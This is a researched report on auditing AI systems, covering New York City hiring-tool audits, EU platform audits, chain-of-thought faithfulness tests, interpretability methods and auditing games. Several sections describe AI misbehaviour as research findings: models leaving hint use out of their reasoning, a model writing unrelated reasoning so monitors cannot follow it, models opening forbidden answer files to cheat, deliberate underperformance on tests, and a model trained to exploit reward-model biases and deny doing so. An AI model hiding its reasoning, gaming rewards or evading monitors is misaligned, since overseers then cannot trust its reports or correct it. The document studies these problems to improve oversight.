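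Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If $s$ of $n$ known members of a group were selected, and $x$ further applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, the group's selection rate lies between

$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$

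If a tool selects 250 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.83. If another 200 applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate could be from 21% to 37.5%. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be from 0.69 to 1.25. By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed the number of applicants with missing data could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because those applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants in sex and race, the share would be 28%.

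*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law's official guidance doesn't settle how auditors should get access to a tool or interpret their evidence. Most employers rent their software, so they and their auditors usually don't have access to the model or its training data.

Enforcement has been weak too. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, and in December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's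 recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect the department to enforce its rules more aggressively in general, and this may extend to hiring software.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits with a much wider scope. It places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), these companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, have an independent audit every year, and act on the auditor's recommendations if the report is not positive. The auditors can demand internal data, so they don't have to rely on outputs alone.

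The first audit reports became public in late 2024. The reports that *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines include EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. One duty under review was to offer users recommendations not based on profiling. An auditor can test this from the outside by opening two accounts, giving them very different viewing histories, choosing the option without profiling on both, and comparing the recommendations. There is no comparably simple test for whether a platform has done enough to reduce its risks to children or elections. The Act sets no number like the impact ratio for this, so much depends on what the auditor accepts as sufficient.

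Auditors can't review every decision a platform makes, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses the role of sampling in these audits. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen removals of posts and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all removals were wrong, she would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, so she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But on a platform that removes a million posts a day, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 wrongful removals. And if 1% of the removed posts were in Maltese, her sample would contain about three of them, too few to tell whether the platform treats Maltese speakers worse than everyone else.

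## Is a language model's stated reasoning an explanation of its answer?

Comparing outputs can show that a hiring model favours one group, but not why. Language models can write out their reasons in plain English, which seems to solve this problem. Even researchers often treat this text, called chain-of-thought, as an account of how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

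### How the text comes about

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. Like everything the model writes, it becomes part of the input for what comes next. If a model writes "the applicant has a 14-month gap" and later "reject", the sentence about the gap was part of the input when it wrote "reject". Writing out intermediate steps improves answers to many problems, so developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

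So the text can be part of the cause of an answer. But the network also does a lot of calculation between tokens, in activations that never become words, and rewarding correct answers does nothing to make the text complete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly writes that the long side of a right triangle is 16, then adds 13, the correct length, to the other two sides. The model gets the right perimeter, but the correction doesn't appear in the text, so following the written steps would give a different answer.

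Researchers can test whether the text of a model's stated reasoning affects its output by altering that text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two such tests. Deleting steps shows whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, and inserting a mistake shows whether the text constrains what the model writes next. Neither test reveals a cause that the text left out.

### The hint test

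To find omissions, researchers plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases gives the hint as a reason.

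If $a_u$ is the answer without the hint, $a_c$ the answer with it, and $t$ the hinted option, the score is

$\text{faithfulness} = \Pr\left[\text{text credits the hint} \mid a_u \ne t,\ a_c = t\right]$

The test comes from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong answers on other grounds.

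Anthropic used six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model it released in February 2025. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the text credited the hint:

| Hint | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 67% | 55% |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 2% | 0% |
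| A visual pattern marks the answer | 39% | 11% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 20% | 6% |
| Leaked grading code contains the answer | 0% | 0% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 52% | 42% |
| Average | 30% | 19% |

In a follow-up paper that spring, Anthropic's researchers reported overall scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Anthropic stressed that a low score means only that a model's text leaves out some of what led to the answer, not that the model is deceptive.

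The test assumes that the hint caused every switch, which isn't always true. The evaluation organisation METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, the test would have counted such switches as concealed use of the hint.

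### Replications and corrections in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) avoided that problem by using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. It tested 12 models whose weights are public and collected 10,276 switched answers. In 69.7% of them, another language model judged that the text credited the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

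DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition. His companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. On the same 10,276 cases, a keyword search gave 74.4%, keywords plus a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and the single judge gave 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, keywords plus the panel gave 98.9%, while the single judge gave 68.3%.

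*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion about judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to Anthropic's original figure with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, as the judge, and much higher with the recent Claude Opus 4.8. All thirty models in the project still followed hints, although less often when the hint was wrong. This corrected Anthropic's claim, made in later system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), that its models hardly used hints any more.

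All thirty models also credited wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that the models sometimes solved unaided. An automated system ran these experiments from a human's plan, and the author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. For the newest models, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning because the developers do not release the full text.

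A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless it is reported with the hints and the judge used to measure it. But the studies all show that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The instructions only told the models to select an option, so an answer without reasons was not necessarily an attempt to conceal them. But a job applicant who received only the answer would still miss most of what the chain of thought contained.

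### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones, and that any summary of a computation has to be incomplete. They took chains of thought that failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the chains of thought had affected those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

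They also had models write many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For one small Google model and the hint about a professor, this chance approached 90% with 16 chains. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, adding more chains hardly raised the chance.

The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but the repeated attempts offer little comfort to someone who receives one explanation. If each text had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be

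$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$

and 90% of recipients would still get a text without it. If the missing factor is what changed the decision, an incomplete explanation is as useless for contesting it as a false one.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

METR argues that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is (A)" without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. But the model needs the text as a scratchpad when a hint takes several steps to decode.

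To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B difficult mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could decode each hint without writing out its reasoning.

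In 21,272 runs, the model could not decode the hint without a chain of thought. METR found only three of these runs in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. Anthropic's test would count the text as unfaithful because it gives a false source for the numbers. METR would accept it because it shows the calculation.

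METR then gave another language model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the hint, and asked it to judge whether the solver had used one. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with a hint and 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on easy hints, because a text that jumps to the right answer without solving the problem looks suspicious.

Those rates would still produce many false alarms where the behaviour is rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers relied on a hint, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 of the other 990. METR's prompts also pushed the models to use the hints, which may have made the texts unusually revealing.

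These results don't carry over to hiring, because a model can react to a name without writing out any reasoning. METR itself warns that simple influences, "such as taking protected classes into account when reviewing a resume", may leave no trace in the model's written reasoning.

### Monitorability

Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, is only about whether a reader of the text can predict or detect what the model does. The invented dream in the example above is unfaithful, but a reader could still tell how the model got 23.

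*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The Google DeepMind team had a language model grade reasoning on both and found high monitorability in several leading models of the time. They caution that these grades don't show how a model would behave if it were trying to evade a monitor.

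OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it clears (TNR):

$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

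OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated on 3 September 2026 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When the two models' chains of thought were equally long, much of the gap closed, but not all of it. On one set of health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave what looked like independent reasons. Astra's final answers to those questions did cite the opinion more often than Sol's did.

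Astra is also much better at following instructions about its chain of thought. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed 60.9% of such instructions, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI's testers told it to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model that can do this could, in principle, write a reassuring chain of thought when told to.

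OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing anything down, so fewer tasks require a chain of thought, which weakens METR's argument. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a result like this.

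Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning left no readable text. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its text.

### Why training on the text spoils it as evidence

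Suppose a developer penalises a hiring model whenever its chain of thought mentions an applicant's sex. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring sex or by using it without saying so. Either way, the chain of thought doesn't mention sex, so an auditor can no longer tell from it whether the model used sex in its decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists this kind of training pressure among the open problems for monitoring.

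Training can damage the chain of thought indirectly. Developers normally train models to give users polite, acceptable answers, and Anthropic notes that this habit could spread to the chain of thought even if nobody grades it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, and is still investigating why the model gained so much control over its text.

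Developers can also try to train models to state their reasoning more faithfully. In a small experiment reported in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), training a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model raised a monitor's score on questions with planted cues from 0.47 to 0.82. The experiment was a single run and tested the same kind of cue used in training. Rewarding reasoning that correctly predicts the model's behaviour is safer than rewarding reasoning that looks good, but a model might still learn to mention planted cues while leaving out everything else that influenced its answer.

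### Explanations requested after the answer

Refused applicants often ask for reasons after the decision. The model then writes a new text, with its earlier answer as part of the input. If the employer starts a new session and pastes in only the application and the refusal, the text of the refusal is all that is available from the original calculation.

Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the method the network used.

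Models have some knowledge of themselves. Young cites earlier work showing that they can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations. The models did this better than other models trained on records of the first models' behaviour, which suggests that they drew on something more than those records. They had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

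In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested self-report more directly. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That is better than chance, but an employer could hardly rely on self-reports that miss about 80% of the time. Naming an injected concept also doesn't show that a model can say why it rejected an applicant.

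### A model's own account as the legal explanation

The explanations that the GDPR and American credit law require must be accurate. If an employer uses a language model to screen applicants and forwards the model's reasons to the people it rejects without checking them, those reasons may be fluent but inaccurate. In its draft, the Dutch data protection authority rejects such unchecked explanations outright.

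The employer can still use the account as a hypothesis. *Position* (2026) describes how to test it by changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether the decision changes accordingly. If the model wrote that it rejected the applicant for her 14-month gap, the employer can resubmit her application without the gap. It should do so several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model still rejects her every time, the stated reason was wrong or at least not decisive.

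If the rejections turn into invitations, the gap mattered, and the employer can tell her so based on the test. But her name may have mattered too, and the only way to find out is to change it as well.

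## What can be learned from a model's internal workings?

An employer can find out whether an employment gap affected a model's decision by resubmitting the application without the gap, but this test doesn't show how the model used it. Learning that requires access to the model's internals (white-box access) and a way to interpret its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A mid-sized language model computes over a million activations for every token. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to make sense of them.

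A pattern of activations may appear whenever a CV mentions an employment gap, but this correlation doesn't show that the pattern affects the model's answer. If a researcher changes the pattern partway through the computation and the answer changes, that is causal evidence that it does.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the input from a model's activations. Suppose a hiring model receives CVs without names or pronouns, and a researcher wonders whether the activations still contain information about the applicant's sex. She runs 2,000 CVs from known men and women through the model, saves the activations $h$ from one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

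$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$

comes out close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. If the probe is right about 90% of new CVs, the information is there, perhaps because of hobbies or the names of schools.

Some probes are little more than an average. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a hypothetical model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. A new text's score is the sum of its three activations, each multiplied by the corresponding average. A text with activations (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) scores 0.67 and is probably about cats, while one with (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.04.

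Probes can also help locate information within a model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) limited each probe to $k$ neurons. When $k = 1$, a successful probe identifies a single neuron closely related to the concept being probed. In the language models studied, early layers seemed to represent many concepts through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that appeared dedicated to one concept.

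High accuracy can come from the probe itself rather than the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in 2019 by giving words random labels and training probes to predict them. The more powerful probes learned the random labels well, so their success on real grammatical categories was weak evidence that the activations encoded those categories.

To test whether the model uses the information and doesn't just contain it, a researcher can remove the direction that the probe found and let the computation continue:

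$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$

For the text about cats, this turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) into roughly (0, 0.2, 0), and the probe's score drops to zero. If the model then stops writing about cats, it probably used that direction. The researcher should also remove a few random directions as a comparison, because any damage to the activations might change the answer. Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran such tests on a language model in 2021 and found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

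### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose a concept before she can train a probe for it. She might instead examine what activates single neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. When only the first concept is present, its direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a cut-off at zero separates them. When two concepts are present, their readings both fall to 0.5, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur together. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*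 points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network with fewer concepts than neurons might still use directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time:

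$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$

The numbers in $f$ are the strengths of the components, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one component. Training minimises

$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the sum is from the real activations. The second is a penalty on total strength, which keeps most components at zero. The columns of $W_d$ are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

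Take $x = (3, 4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, and ignore the constants. A single component in the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives its lowest total at a strength of 4.5, where the error of 0.25 and the penalty of 4.5 add up to 4.75. Two components, one for each neuron, give their lowest total, 6.5, at strengths of 2.5 and 3.5. Training therefore favours the single component. But an exact reconstruction needs a strength of 5, so the penalty makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by fixing the number of active components instead of penalising their strength.

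Researchers then collect texts on which a component is active and have a language model write a label for it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of components from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set that component to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is causal evidence that the component affects what the model writes, although the test used a strength that never occurs naturally.

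Many labels are much less convincing. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, labels one component of an SAE for Qwen3-32B "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". This is a single example, but a component chosen at random may have a similarly confusing label.

The reconstruction also loses a substantial amount of information that the model uses. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million components on GPT-4. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction reduced the model's predictions to about the quality of those from a model trained with a tenth of the computation. If a refusal depended on some of the lost information, no list of labelled components would include it.

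### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed a practical test in which the team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, but probes limited to a few SAE components did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still considered SAEs useful for exploring what a model might contain. Latent Space, an AI engineering podcast, describes the same problem in commercial work, where classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat SAEs at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

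In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a version of the sanity check used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and an automatic scoring method rated the components about as readable as those from trained models. A random network still receives real text, so some components will respond to particular words. Readable labels are therefore poor evidence that anyone has found what the network learned.

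SAEs also vary from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. The SAEs had 131,000 components each and shared about 30% of them. If an employer said that a component called "unreliable worker" had contributed to a refusal, someone who trained a second SAE might not find that component.

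### Attribution graphs

A list of active components doesn't show how they produced the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing this, called attribution graphs. It replaces parts of the network with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict what a layer will output from what goes into it. Researchers can then calculate how much each active component adds to later ones. If component $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to component $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

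$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$

The contributions to a component add up to its total input, apart from a constant. The graph shows whatever the transcoders miss as error, which has a size but no label.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which combined with components for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both two-step recall and a shortcut.

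The researchers tested the graph by switching off the Texas components and inserting ones for California from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they inserted components for Georgia instead, it answered "Atlanta". These results are much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers made the changes in the original model and got the answers that the graph predicted.

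But it was also one of the better cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Interpreting the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. In a companion paper on a small research model, a version of the network built from the best transcoders chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Researchers can correct for the difference on a single prompt by adding the error back in, but then part of the answer comes from an error they cannot interpret.

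In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a method for tracing a model's answers through its own neurons, without a replacement network. They found that neurons can describe a computation about as compactly as SAE components, contrary to what most researchers had assumed.

A traced path may not be the only good explanation of a model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers found many parts of the same network that reproduced its behaviour, and many logical descriptions that fitted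 each part. Descriptions that were incompatible with each other also passed causal tests.

For the rejected applicant, one graph might suggest that her gap lowered an estimate of her reliability, and another that it lowered an estimate of her experience. She would want to contest the first by explaining the gap and the second by listing what she did during it. Nobody knows how common such conflicts are in large models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

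### Translating activations into words

Reading a graph takes an expert, so researchers have looked for tools that give results in ordinary language. A language model scores each token $y$ with $h^\top W_y$ at the last layer. The logit lens, an early tool of this kind, applies the same formula to an earlier layer to list the tokens that already score highly there. Halfway through the Dallas prompt, "Texas" might be near the top. The output is only a ranking of tokens, and it is often meaningless in early layers.

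More recent tools produce whole sentences. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles could recover some information that the other model had learned in training but that wasn't in the prompt. Neuronpedia now also offers natural language autoencoders, which represent activations with a written description instead of an SAE's components. One model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it.

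Unlike a probe's score, a translator's description of activations can include facts that come from the translator rather than the original model. If the activations contain "Dallas", a translator that knows geography may add "Texas" whether or not the original model made that connection. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the translator's own knowledge. On several tests used to evaluate such tools, they also found that a language model given only the input text did as well as the tools did with the activations.

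A low reconstruction error is some evidence that a description is accurate, because no one could rebuild the activations from a description that contained nothing relevant. But one false phrase in a long description may hardly affect the error. To check a phrase, a researcher would have to change the matching part of the activations and see whether the model's output changes as the phrase implies. A description also covers only what can be put into words, and some steps of a hiring decision may be impossible to describe that way.

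### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argues that much of this effort to untangle networks was unnecessary. He says that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, some of which came from his own earlier work. He thinks most neurons have one main role, and that what look like unrelated roles are usually offshoots of it. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

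Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes have the opposite effect. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

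His figures for language models are preliminary. The one for GPT-2 XL in 2026 comes from the Hindustan Times:

| Model | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, studied in 2023 | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, studied again in 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, studied in 2026 | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

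The Qwen figures count "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, which can have different roles. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same model, but the tools and the standard for success both changed. Cammarata himself writes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

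Deciding what counts as one thing is the hard part. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to support Cammarata, but an inventive enough person can find something in common between almost any six objects. A label should therefore have to predict what else will activate the neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, claims that neurons are predictable as well as easy to describe. Both works come from Goodfire.

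Other methods count a neuron's meanings differently. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to break down a neuron's behaviour into single conditions, then groups similar conditions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the program found about five meanings per neuron. Cammarata might regard many of those as offshoots of one role.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, have since tested neurons causally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined what neurons add to the model's output and switched neurons off to check. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two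 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

This is evidence from outside Goodfire for part of Cammarata's claim, but it doesn't answer the objections of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks the essay defines "one meaning" too loosely and that readable parts don't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates the second point with a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. A thousand active neurons form almost 500,000 pairs, and labeling each neuron doesn't show what any pair does. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the relevant kind, so 2% would be more than 30,000.

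Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron is much easier than explaining what the network does with it. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

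Goodfire also has money at stake. IBTimes UK puts its February 2026 valuation at $1.25 billion, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with it. Nanda works for a competitor, and his team had already moved away from SAEs. The best evidence will probably come from outsiders who use neuron labels to predict what a model does on new inputs.

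### Commercial use

Companies already use some of these methods, mostly to monitor models. Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The Japanese company Rakuten has put interpretability tools into production, Latent Space reports. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two analysts at Barclays describe a method for monitoring AI. A monitor can be useful without explaining why the model did anything, as long as it is right often enough to justify the false alarms. Its owner can measure that on labelled examples.

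Simpler methods often work better here too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a model's neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire has also used probes during training. In one experiment, models were given maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating. Booth reports that the company has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. The technique has the same weakness as training on a chain of thought, because a model might learn to cheat in a way that the probe can't detect.

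Explaining why one applicant was rejected is much harder. The employer probably rents the model and can't see its activations. Even the supplier would have to analyse a CV and instructions that run to several thousand tokens. The inventors of the available methods found them satisfying on only a quarter of much shorter prompts. No published method reliably produces a complete account of such a decision, and a partial account might omit the factor that the applicant could have contested.

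A narrower and more realistic question is whether a model used a particular kind of information, such as race or sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave language models hiring tasks that included details about the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, generally in favour of black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks then found the directions in the models' activations that were related to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models were running. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, which is good evidence that the models had been using that information.

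Altering an application and resubmitting it can show whether a gap in an applicant's CV affected the decision. This doesn't work for her sex, because a model can infer it from dozens of small clues, and removing them all would leave a different CV. Changing the model's activations tests the effect of that inference directly, without altering the application.

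## Can auditors find behaviour that a model conceals?

Checking whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex is a fairly narrow job because the investigator knows what to look for, but an auditor of a general-purpose language model often doesn't. The model might flatter its users, covertly favour one country's interests or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous skills, and it might also have learned in training to deny this. If the auditor finds nothing, she can't tell from the audit alone whether the model is fine or her methods missed the problem.

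Researchers therefore test audit methods on models whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the behaviour, it can count misses as well as hits. If it includes some models without a hidden behaviour, it can also count false alarms.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

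Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game in March 2025. Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model that learns them can raise its score without giving better answers. The researchers trained a language model to exploit these biases and not to reveal this when asked. For example, the model departed from the standard style when writing Python code, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

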